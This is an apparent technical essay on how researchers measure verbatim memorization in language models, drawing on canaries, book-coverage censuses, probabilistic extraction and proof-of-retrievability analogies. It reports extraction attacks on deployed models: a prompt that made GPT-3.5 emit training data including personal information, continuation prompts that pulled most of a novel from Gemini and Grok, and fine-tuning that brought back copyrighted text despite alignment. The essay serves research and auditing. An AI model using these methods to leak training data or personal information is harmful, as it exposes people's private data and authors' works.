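*The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports that language models are more likely to memorize canaries to which they assign low probability, but unlikely to produce them in ordinary use. A developer could therefore overestimate how much ordinary text a model has memorized, or see no canaries in its output and wrongly conclude that it has memorized nothing. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which trained models both on repeated children's stories and on stories with random tokens attached, cautions that the random tokens may be less representative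 of the documents that language models memorize. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that predicts one character at a time memorized random digits more readily than random words. They advise testers to plant highly unusual strings to estimate the worst case, and strings closer to the training text to estimate the average.

The same string can also give different test results in different training runs. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code* by fine-tuning models (training existing models further on a particular task). In their simplest task, the model learned to rewrite rough emails. Some of the rewritten emails ended with a four-digit code, and the researchers varied whether the rough version included the code.

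When the rough email showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the prompt, even after seeing the email many times in training. When the rough email hid the code, the model had to predict it from the rest of the email, such as the sender's name, and could learn to recall it reliably. In both cases, the model would pass a test that leaves the code in the prompt.

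A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, canaries that appeared only twice had exposure well above the baseline when the data also included canaries repeated up to 64 times. When every canary appeared twice, exposure fell to the baseline. The second run contained fewer canary examples, so the exact cause of the change is unclear. A canary that appeared a few times near the end of training could also have higher exposure than one that appeared much more often but earlier. By contrast, whether a sentinel survives depends only on whether the server kept that block.

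Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low reading under one set of conditions is not enough evidence of low risk under another. Their experiments cover fine-tuning, so the size of these effects may differ in models trained from scratch.

Canaries are most useful for comparing ways of training a model. Google planted them in the training data for Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once among a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Those that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, meaning they were roughly 1,000 times more likely than a random phrase but still far too unlikely to extract. Such results can help a developer decide how much the model may learn from any small group of users. They can't show whether a finished model holds a certain book, and canaries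 can't be added after training.

### Scoring every passage of a book

To find out how much of a book a model holds, researchers test the whole book. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 method takes a window of 100 tokens at the start of the book, uses the first 50 as the prompt and computes the probability that the model produces the next 50 exactly. It then moves the window forward 10 characters and repeats the calculation, continuing to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap heavily because researchers usually don't know how a developer divided the text for training, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another.

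The results give a figure called coverage:

coverage(τ) = (characters inside at least one suffix with probability τ or more) / (characters in the book).

Suppose a text has 1,000 characters, and three suffixes reach the threshold τ. They span characters 201 to 400, 301 to 500 and 801 to 950. Together they cover 450 characters, counting the overlap once, so coverage is 45 percent. A character counts if at least one suffix that contains it reaches the threshold.

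Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 200 books and 14 models, with a threshold of 0.1 percent. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training. A random sample of passages from the collection suggested that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of it. But this average is a poor guide to how much of any one book the model memorized, just as the result for one passage is a poor guide to the next. The model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 percent, while its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2 percent.

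Coverage also varies between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Even for the same model and book, coverage can depend on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. A census therefore checks every part of a book, but only for text that one kind of prompt brings out.

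The threshold of 0.1 percent was deliberately cautious. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the method on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of its roughly 62,000 windows had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵. A suffix with a probability of one in a million would not have counted as memorized, even though it would have been far more probable than any of these windows.

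In their 2026 census, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one taken from a matched control. They paired each of four books in Books3 with a later book by the same author that was published after Llama 3.1's training, and scored every window in both. They used the highest score in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one.

They first removed older text that the controls quote, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B then ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book.

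| Book | Coverage above the control's highest score | Coverage at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window scored above the threshold of 10⁻²⁴.

A threshold of this kind has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because it is the highest score in one other book. If a book and its control were equally new to the model, the highest-scoring window would be about as likely to come from either. The single window in *Killer Instinct* is therefore no evidence of memorization. But chance is not a plausible explanation for two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* scoring above its control, and most of that text stays above the threshold when the threshold is raised 100,000-fold. A poorly matched control would be a more serious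 problem, and only two of the four pairs come from the same series.

These figures measure evidence of memorization. Many of the counted windows have probabilities far too small for anyone to obtain their text by sampling.

### Continuing a book from its opening

A census prompts the model with the 50 tokens that precede each passage in the book. Even full coverage shows only that the model can produce each passage when given the text just before it, and someone using these prompts to extract the book would already need at least half of it. A harder test prompts the model with only the book's opening.

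Cooper and colleagues' 2025 recovery of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B was a test of this kind. They started with a six-token prompt and used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of one. Their program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt, dropping the oldest tokens once the prompt reached 3,000. From then on, the model was continuing its own output. When it signaled the end of the text, which it tended to do at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was as long as the 304-page book and had a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

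Companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually allow this much control. In *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers gave four such models the opening of a book, told them to continue it exactly, and then repeatedly asked for more. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, mostly on books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily.

The output was less exact than Llama's, so the researchers needed a measure that allowed small errors without counting chance resemblances. They called it near-verbatim recall, and a program computes it as follows.

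1. It finds runs of words that match the book exactly and occur in the same order.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discards any shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words in what is left, without the gaps, and divides by the number of words in the book.

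Suppose a model is continuing a 1,000-word story. It reproduces 60 words, gets one wrong and reproduces the next 70. Much later it reproduces another 80. The first two runs join into a block with 130 matching words, but the last is too short to count on its own, so near-verbatim recall is 13 percent. A passage produced out of order may not count either.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 76.8 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent for xAI's Grok 3. Their longest blocks had 9,070 and 6,337 matching words, respectively. The researchers didn't need a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) for either model, although Google's copyright filter cut off some early runs. Two other models refused at first, and the researchers eventually obtained widely varying amounts of text from them.

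Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books gave a recall of 10 percent or less, but even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3's recall of 1.3 percent for *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. Much of the other output imitated the books' plots and used their characters' names without matching the wording, so recall rightly excludes it. Extraction of a control novel published in July 2025 failed at the first step with all four models.

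Long blocks are strong evidence that a model holds a continuous stretch of text, because the model is given none of the book's text after the opening. Low recall is much weaker evidence that the text is missing. A run could stop because of a refusal or a server error, and changing Gemini's settings changed its recall considerably. Each figure comes from a single run, for which the researchers chose the settings that had produced the most text.

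For Gemini and Grok, the researchers claim only that the recovered text was in the training data, not that the whole book was. This may be overcautious, because a model seems unlikely to learn three-quarters of a novel, in order, from sources that left out the rest. But even if the whole novel was in the training data, the model may not have memorized the quarter that the researchers did not recover.

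### Estimating what has not appeared

Some researchers want to know how much a model has memorized in total, not whether it holds a certain book. They can generate a large amount of text with the model, count the different training passages in it, and estimate how many more would appear if they continued. Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared this to estimating the number of fish in a lake.

To estimate how many fish a lake holds, an ecologist can catch N fish, mark them and throw them back, then later catch K fish and count the L that have marks. The estimate is NK/L. If the ecologist marks 100 fish, and 20 of the next 100 have marks, the lake should hold about 500. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Models are far more likely to produce some memorized passages than others, so the method gives estimates of how much they have memorized that are much too low.

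The error can be large. Suppose half of a model's memorized output comes from 100 common passages and the other half from a million rare ones. A sample of 1,000 memorized outputs will contain nearly all the common passages and about 500 rare ones, or roughly 600 different passages. A second sample will also contain about 600, but only about 100 passages, nearly all of them common, will appear in both. The estimated total is therefore 600 × 600 / 100 = 3,600, although the model has memorized more than a million.

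Nasr and colleagues instead used a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised. In its basic form, the estimated chance that the next output will be new is the share of outputs so far that have appeared exactly once. In the example, about 500 of the 1,000 outputs are rare passages that have appeared once, so the estimate is about 50 percent, which is correct. To estimate further ahead, a program simulates the next output using these probabilities, adds it to the counts, and repeats this many times.

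The method still greatly underestimated the number of sequences for GPT-Neo 6B. From the model's first billion tokens of output, Nasr and colleagues predicted 3,564,957 different sequences, but their full attack, with 500 times as much text, recovered more than 30 million. A sequence that appears once in 100 billion tokens will probably be absent from the first billion, and it is hard to estimate from the counts how many such sequences there are. Estimates from larger samples were better, and Good–Turing consistently gave better lower bounds than the other methods they tried.

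A storage audit also estimates a total from a sample, but the customer chooses which blocks to request, so every block has a known chance of being tested. When a model generates text, its probabilities determine which passages appear, and the passages it rarely produces are the hardest to count.

Estimates from small samples can even rank models incorrectly. From a billion tokens of output each, the method predicted that Pythia-1.4B had memorized about 4.4 million sequences and GPT-Neo 6B about 3.6 million. With much more output, Pythia-1.4B began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo 6B turned out to have memorized more.

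## How much effort may extraction take?

A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every string some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any text. Sceptics of extraction results therefore compare such a model to a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type the works of Shakespeare. Choosing at random among the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary would produce a given 50-token passage about once in 10²²⁵ attempts. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that what matters is how many attempts a model needs to produce a text, compared with how many it needs for similar text it has never seen. A definition of extraction that doesn't limit the number of attempts can't make this distinction.

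### Budgets in cryptography

Cryptographers usually let the extractor's allowed running time depend on the prover. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor may run longer against a prover that succeeds less often, and Dodis and colleagues apply the same idea to storage. In their game, the customer audits the server once, and an extractor then tries to recover the file by querying the server's program. They count the extractor's running time only if the server passes the audit. If a server passes one audit in 1,000 and extraction takes a million steps, the average is 1,000 steps per audit. Their extractors run in time polynomial in the file's length, the security parameter and 1/ε, where ε is the share of challenges that the server answers correctly.

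They also separate two guarantees that differ in how long the extractor may run.

- **Knowledge soundness** requires an efficient extractor. A server that passes audits must store the file in a form from which someone could recover it in reasonable time.
- **Information soundness** puts no limit on the extractor's running time. The server's data must determine the file, but recovering it could take longer than anyone can wait.

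The product of two large primes, for example, determines the primes, but computing them from it can take impractically long. A server that answered audits from data encoded in a similarly hard-to-reverse way would meet the weaker guarantee, information soundness, but not the stronger one. Dodis and colleagues still consider information soundness meaningful because it stops a server from saving space by deleting part of the file.

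Information soundness, the weaker guarantee, allows shorter challenges in schemes with a limited number of audits. The proof that extraction is efficient requires the customer to pick every block position independently. Specifying 128 blocks of a one-gigabyte file this way takes about 3,300 bits, at 26 bits per position. With information soundness, a few hundred bits can generate all the positions.

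In these schemes the extractor can't check individual responses, so it may end up with several candidate files. For example, a server might guess at each audit which of ten files is the customer's, and pass one time in ten. The customer therefore keeps a short hash of the true file, which the extractor uses to pick the right candidate. The number of candidates may grow as ε falls, in proportion to at most 1/ε³.

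### Why one attempt is too few

The standard prefix test allows one attempt with greedy decoding. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.5 at one position in a suffix, and gives the right token a probability of 1 everywhere else. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so repeating the test doesn't help. If the model samples instead, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, and the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 0.95.

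Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) report a real case in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Pythia 12B's greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, then diverged because the next correct token ranked second. Every later token of the true suffix ranked first, given the true text before it. Under top-k decoding with k = 40, the model produces the whole suffix with probability 16.2 percent, or about once in six attempts.

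Their definition allows for repeated attempts. Let p_z be the generation probability of a passage's suffix, given its prefix. The passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if at least one of n independent attempts produces the suffix with probability p or more:

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

Greedy extraction is the special case n = p = 1. The new measure takes no more computation, because one pass of the passage through the model gives p_z, which then goes into the formula. To check this method, Hayes and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they estimated p_z as the share of continuations that matched the suffix, and used it to calculate the chance of at least one success. The results agreed with those from the single pass.

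They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron company that are part of the Pile, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes.

| Model | Greedy decoding, one attempt | Top-k sampling, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The right-hand column has a ceiling because no number of attempts with top-k sampling can produce a suffix that contains a token outside the 40 most probable at its position.

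Greedy decoding can also overstate what ordinary users would see. If the correct token is the most likely one at each of 50 positions, with a probability of 0.9 each time, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix on the first attempt, while someone who samples needs about 580 attempts for a 95 percent chance of reproducing it. For Pythia 2.8B, the rate of (n, p)-discoverable extraction approaches the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts per email if p is 50 percent, and after about 169 if p is 99.9 percent. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had a higher rate of (n, p)-discoverable extraction for every number of attempts.

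The problem of predictable text returns when the budget is large. Cooper and colleagues found that 10.4 percent of 50-token Wikipedia suffixes dated after OLMo 2 32B's training data had a probability above zero under top-k decoding with k = 40. With unlimited attempts, a tester would count all of these as extractable. The right-hand column of the table therefore does not measure memorization.

As a check, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia on 10,000 emails it had not seen, taken from a spam-filtering dataset. With 500,000 attempts and p = 90 percent, the model produced 0.3 percent of these emails' suffixes, compared with 4.4 percent for the Enron emails. The unseen emails only loosely resemble Enron's office mail, so the type of text may explain some of the gap.

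Hayes and colleagues recommend no particular values of n and p. A developer might accept a stock phrase coming out after a few attempts, but not a phone number, and could limit how many queries a user may send. An attacker still has to recognize the right text among the n outputs, but Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can check many secrets elsewhere. Someone with a list of possible numbers for Dana Reyes, for example, could call each one.

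### Counting near-verbatim text

Exact matching makes extraction look harder than it is. Llama 1 13B produces the *Gatsby* suffix exactly with probability 0.1431, so it takes 20 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once. The model's greedy continuation, which differs slightly in wording, has a probability of 0.1477, and a third version has 0.0671. A reader would recognize all three as the same passage. If every continuation within five token edits counts, the probability is at least 0.716, and three attempts are enough for a 95 percent chance.

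It is hard to compute such a total directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two positions. Sampling is also expensive, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues use a version of beam search instead:

1. The program finds the 40 most probable next tokens after the prefix and keeps the best 20 as the start of a beam.
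2. It extends each of the 20 partial continuations with its own 40 most probable tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable.
3. It repeats this until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keeps all 800 candidates at the last step.
4. It discards every candidate more than five edits from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The program computes each candidate's exact probability, so the sum of these probabilities can't exceed the true near-verbatim probability. The sum may be lower, because the search can drop a good continuation from the beam early. The search takes about as much compute as 20 samples. For one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, it found 89 percent of the near-verbatim probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

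This works for memorized text because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1 percent can contain few unlikely tokens. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is less than 0.001, so the continuation can depart from the first choice at no more than nine positions. Its tokens usually all rank among the model's top 20.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data.

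| Criterion | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding produces the suffix | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Both changes to the test affect the count, and together they raise it about fourfold. Rates for newer Wikipedia passages stayed close to zero under all these criteria.

For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages reached the 0.1 percent threshold only when near-verbatim versions counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, so no number of attempts would have produced it. Sometimes the only difference was a space, as when the model wrote "money— that" where the book has "money—that". The near-verbatim probability of that passage was 0.777, so most single attempts produce it to within five edits, but a tester who required an exact match would never extract it.

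### A minimum cost for the attacker

A developer who wants to protect a text needs to know the least effort that would extract it. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) propose a definition of this effort in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. An online model service is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected collection of texts if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it emit any stretch of l tokens from the collection. The idea comes from cryptography, where a system has b bits of security if any attack that succeeds with probability p requires at least p × 2ᵇ units of work.

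The easiest stretch to extract determines b for the whole collection:

b = −log₂(largest p_z in the collection).

If the largest probability is 1/1,024, b is 10. If greedy decoding reproduces even one stretch of l tokens, b is 0. Extraction is easier for someone who will accept any of the protected stretches. With M stretches, the chance that a single query emits one of them can be up to M times 2⁻ᵇ, so a million stretches can reduce the protection by about 20 bits.

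A proof of knowledge sets an upper limit on the effort of extraction, which a single working extractor is enough to establish. This definition instead sets a lower limit, which has to hold for every possible attacker, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

To estimate the limit, Liu, Evans and Xiong assume that an attacker can choose the decoding settings afresh for each token. If the correct token ranks r-th, the best choice is to allow only the top r tokens and raise the temperature, a setting that evens out their probabilities, until all r are about equally likely. The correct token then comes up with probability of about 1/r, and no other setting can do better. The estimate for a stretch is the product of these fractions:

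p_z ≤ 1/(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_l).

Suppose 46 tokens of a 50-token stretch rank first, three rank second and one ranks fifth. The product of the reciprocal ranks is 1/(2 × 2 × 2 × 5) = 1/40, so b is about 5.3. In Hayes and colleagues' Pythia example, where a single token ranked second, the estimate is 1/2, compared with 0.162 under fixed settings.

No real attacker could do this, since it requires knowing the rank of each correct token in advance. That makes the estimate cautious, but it still falls short of the definition in two ways. First, the bound covers only decoding settings for a given prompt. The claim that the true preceding text is the best prompt rests on experiments, not a proof, and a prompt that works better, such as a secret trigger planted in training, would break the guarantee. Second, when the service reveals probabilities for only, say, the top 20 tokens, the method uses the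 model's ordinary probability for any token ranked lower, which can be far below 1/r.

In the experiments, the amount of text that could be extracted depended heavily on the sampling settings. On web text from the Pile, sampling from Llama 3.1 8B with k = 40 could extract only about 1.5 percent of 50-token stretches, even with 100,000 attempts, because the rest contained a token outside the top 40. The rank-based estimate does not have this limit.

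In a test of defences on book text, about 20 percent of stretches could be extracted from the original Llama model with an estimated 2³² queries (about four billion) or fewer. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid verbatim reproduction cut this to 0.4 percent. Restricting what the service reveals and what users can control cut it further, to 0.03 percent. These restrictions didn't change the weights, so b describes the service and can't show what the weights hold. A low b doesn't show memorization either, because some text outside the training data would also take few queries to extract.

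### Memorized but out of reach

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* replaces the older definitions with one that has two conditions. For a fixed extraction procedure, a budget of n queries and a tolerance δ, a text is extractably memorized if:

1. its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls, which is the evidence of memorization; and
2. a fixed procedure produces it within n queries with probability at least 1 − δ, by sampling or by another decoding method of comparable cost.

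Cooper and colleagues set δ at 5 percent and use a budget of 100,000 queries as an illustration. A text with generation probability p needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, so this budget is enough only for texts with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ or higher. Based on the controls for *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold for memorization in Llama 3.1 70B is 10⁻²¹. A passage at that threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

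Passages above the memorization threshold cover 68.5 percent of the book, but passages that could be extracted verbatim within the budget cover 12.3 percent. Allowing five edits raises the second figure to 18.7 percent. The budget is a choice, and a larger one would make more of the book extractable.

The condition mentions other decoding methods because a low probability doesn't always mean a text is hard to produce. If the right token ranks first at each of 50 positions, with a probability of 0.6 each time, the whole passage has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹². Sampling would need hundreds of billions of attempts, but greedy decoding produces the passage on the first attempt.

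More than half of the book lies between the two thresholds. Whether the model holds this text depends on which cryptographic definition one borrows. No published work seems to apply these definitions to language models, so the comparison here is an inference. The threshold from the controls resembles Bellare and Goldreich's knowledge error κ, because each marks roughly how well a system can do without the knowledge. Their extractor may take time proportional to 1/(p − κ), where p is the probability that Bob convinces Alice, so a passage with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would count as known even if recovering it took ten billion attempts. They allow this because Alice needs the extractor only when Bob convinces her. Someone who wants a passage from a model has to make all the attempts, so the allowance makes little sense here.

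Under information soundness, the extractor has unlimited time, and the question is whether the weights determine the passage. Often they only narrow down the possibilities. If the model gives the passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, at most ten billion continuations can be at least that probable, so the extractor could list them all and the passage would be among them. Picking it out would take about 33 more bits of information. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose carry roughly 150 bits, so the model would supply about four-fifths of the information and the tester the rest.

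Dodis and colleagues' extractor also needs outside help to choose from a list, but one short hash is enough for a whole file. A tester of a language model would need 33 bits for every such passage, which adds up to about a fifth of the information in a whole book. A storage customer who had to keep that much would not say the server held the file. It seems more accurate to say that the model holds part of each passage.

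Under knowledge soundness, text counts as held only if an efficient algorithm can recover it, and nobody has found one for most of the text between the thresholds. A better algorithm could change that conclusion even if the model stayed the same. Beam search, using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, has already recovered passages covering 1.8 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 samples would probably have missed.

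## What held text does prompting miss?

More attempts or a better search can bring out text that a model would otherwise rarely produce. Neither is enough if the system responds differently when a request looks like an extraction attempt. Juels and Kaliski had to deal with this problem before they could define a proof of retrievability.

### A server that recognizes an extraction

Their definition assumes that the server has no memory of earlier challenges, but real servers keep logs, and a log could reveal an extraction. In the example with the 2-gigabyte file, an audit requests 1,000 blocks, while recovering the file means requesting all 154 million. The server can't tell from a single challenge whether it belongs to an audit or an extraction, because the positions look random. But a server that counted requests could answer the first million correctly, the most the customer's audits can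 ever use, and ignore the rest. It would pass every audit, yet an extraction would recover less than 1 percent of the blocks.

Juels and Kaliski accept that such a server is a real possibility. They argue that any useful definition must restrict the server somehow, because a server that can detect an extraction can always refuse to take part. They therefore ask what the customer could recover from a snapshot of the server's complete state at one moment. The extractor rewinds the server to the snapshot before each challenge, so the server's counter never gets past one. Memory can help a server withhold the file, but it doesn't let the server delete the file and still pass audits.

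The definition suits a customer who wants the file back. A server that holds a perfect copy but won't answer fails the audit just as an empty server would, and the customer can move to another provider. But an author who suspects that a language model holds a novel wants the text to count as held even if the model normally declines to produce it. A refusal doesn't show whether the model holds the novel.

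A language model can respond differently to a request for stored text based on the prompt alone, without any memory of earlier requests, so being easy to rewind doesn't solve the author's problem. The sentinel scheme works because the questions in an audit look like the questions in an extraction. But companies train chat models to decline requests for long verbatim passages, so the prompts a tester would naturally try may be the least likely to work.

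### What a failed attempt is worth

A POR theorem covers any efficient server that passes its audits often enough, with only a small chance of failure. A memorization experiment covers one model and the prompts the researchers tried. One successful prompt is enough to show that the text is extractable, but if none works, the result applies only to those prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible prompts of 50 tokens, so no experiment can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

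Failure to extract a text is some evidence that the text was absent from the training data, although Cooper and colleagues state that it is not. The weight of that evidence depends on how often the test extracts text that the model does hold. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to hold a passage as not, and the test never extracts text that the model doesn't hold. If the test extracts 75 percent of held text, a failure lowers the probability that the model holds the passage from 50 percent to 20 percent. If it extracts only 3.5 percent, a failure lowers the probability only to 49 percent. These two success rates come from an experiment on two versions of the same OpenAI model.

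### Two versions of GPT-3.5

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI had aligned this model, which means training it further to hold conversations and decline certain requests. A sibling model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was not conversational and behaved more like a program that continues text.

The researchers first adapted their usual random-prompt attack to the chat model and generated 50 million tokens. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens were part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in their 9-terabyte collection of web text, compared with 0.85 percent for the sibling. They write that the chat model appears 50 times more private than any earlier model, but that figure doesn't fit every model in the paper, since OPT 1.3B, a much smaller model from Meta, had a rate of 0.031 percent. Anyone relying on this test would still have concluded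 that alignment had nearly eliminated the problem.

Another kind of prompt made the chat model output training text 150 times more often, at about three times the rate of the underlying model. With about $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9 percent contained some that the model had memorized. The method did not work on any other commercial model they tried. The models are now old, but the experiment is still one of the clearest cases of a standard test missing memorized text.

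To find out how much a prefix test would have missed, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages the chat model had produced and prompted both models with all but the last 50 tokens of each.

| | Chat model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact completion of the last 50 tokens | 3.5% | 75% |
| Exact or nearly exact completion | about 7.5% | 84% |

The chat model had already produced every one of these passages, yet a prefix test would have missed more than 90 percent of them. On GPT-Neo 6B, the same kind of test missed only about a quarter of the sequences that an attack recovered. The instruct model's high score suggests that both models learned the passages before OpenAI trained them for different uses. The passages were not a random sample of what the chat model held, because a prompt had already elicited them. The test's success rate on text that no prompt has elicited is unknown.

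The chat format probably explains part of the difference. The service wraps the user's text in markers and has the model begin a reply, so the model is not directly continuing the passage. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing such a model for memorization is difficult without access to the version from before alignment.

### Text around the prefix

Language models in commercial products rarely receive a prefix alone. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, studied whether such additions change what prefix tests find. They used 50,000 random web passages from the Pile and three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2), all trained to follow instructions.

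For each passage, they computed the probability that the model would produce the next 32 tokens under three conditions: with the prefix alone, with a related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before it. They counted a passage as extractable under a condition if this probability exceeded e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. At that probability, an attacker would need about six million attempts for an even chance of producing those tokens.

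Most extractable passages were extractable under all three conditions, and this group grew as the prefix became longer. Adding a document pushed passages below the threshold more often than above it. But in every model some passages were extractable only when a document came first, so a test that used the prefix alone would have missed them.

Related documents tended to lower the probability more than unrelated ones, especially when the prefix was short. For Llama 3 with 32-token prefixes, 318 of the 50,000 passages reached the threshold under at least one condition. For the median passage among these, the probability with a related document was about 29 percent of the probability with an unrelated one. With 128-token prefixes, 858 passages did, and the difference almost disappeared, evidently because a long exact prefix outweighs the text before it.

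Most changes of status occurred close to the threshold, so many reflect a modest change in probability. But the same pattern appeared when Satvaty and colleagues varied the threshold between about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. The experiment compares each passage with itself in different contexts, so it can't show how many of the extractable passages were merely predictable. Wrapping the prefix in a chat format also substantially lowered measured memorization in all three models, which fits the result for GPT-3.5.

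A tester could try each passage in several contexts and keep the best result. Any matched controls would then need the same contexts, because each extra context also gives unseen text another chance to score well.

### When fine-tuning brings text back

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, so a tester can change the weights as well as the prompt. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a plot summary into a passage in a given author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books, but none of the books' text. In one version, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

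They collected 100 outputs for each summary of a 300- to 500-word passage, then measured the share of the book's words that fell inside a matching run of at least five words. A run could match any part of the book, but they removed phrases that already appeared in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4 percent of a book on average and produced no matching run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, average coverage across the three models was 48.5 percent. Coverage reached about 90 percent for some books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

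Cooper and colleagues object that the paper, like several others, relies on short matches without a matched comparison. Five words are only about seven tokens, and in their Wikipedia experiment, even ten-token matches occurred about a quarter as often for unseen text as for training text. The scoring also allows many chance matches. For a 100,000-word book, the outputs come to roughly 10 million words, and each run of five can match at any of about 100,000 positions. That makes about a trillion possible pairings, or 40 bits, whereas a five-word phrase carries only about 20 bits. Many five-word matches would therefore occur even if the model had never seen the book.

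Liu and colleagues ran two controls, comparing the test books with unrelated books and with the outputs for those books, and they report that chance matches were well below their results. These controls measure how often unrelated prose shares phrases, but not how many phrases a model could guess from a detailed summary after learning to write like a novelist. The best test of that would be a novel published after the models were trained, but all 81 test books came out before then.

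The lengths of the matching runs help separate strong evidence from weak. The table shows what share of the covered words belonged to runs of each length.

| Longest run containing the word | Fine-tuned on an unrelated author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

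For unrelated authors, runs of at least 50 words account for only about 3 percentage points of the 48.5 percent average. Such a run carries roughly 200 bits, so chance can't explain it, but a typical book has few of them. In GPT-4o's outputs, however, these runs covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, so the objection about short matches is weak for these books.

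Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can either teach a model a text or reveal one it already held, depending on what the new data contains. Murakami's novels don't contain *Coraline*, and a plot summary can't supply 50 consecutive words of it once shared phrases are removed. The long runs must therefore have come from what the model had already learned. In POR terms, fine-tuning can be a legitimate step in an extractor as long as the extractor doesn't supply the file itself.

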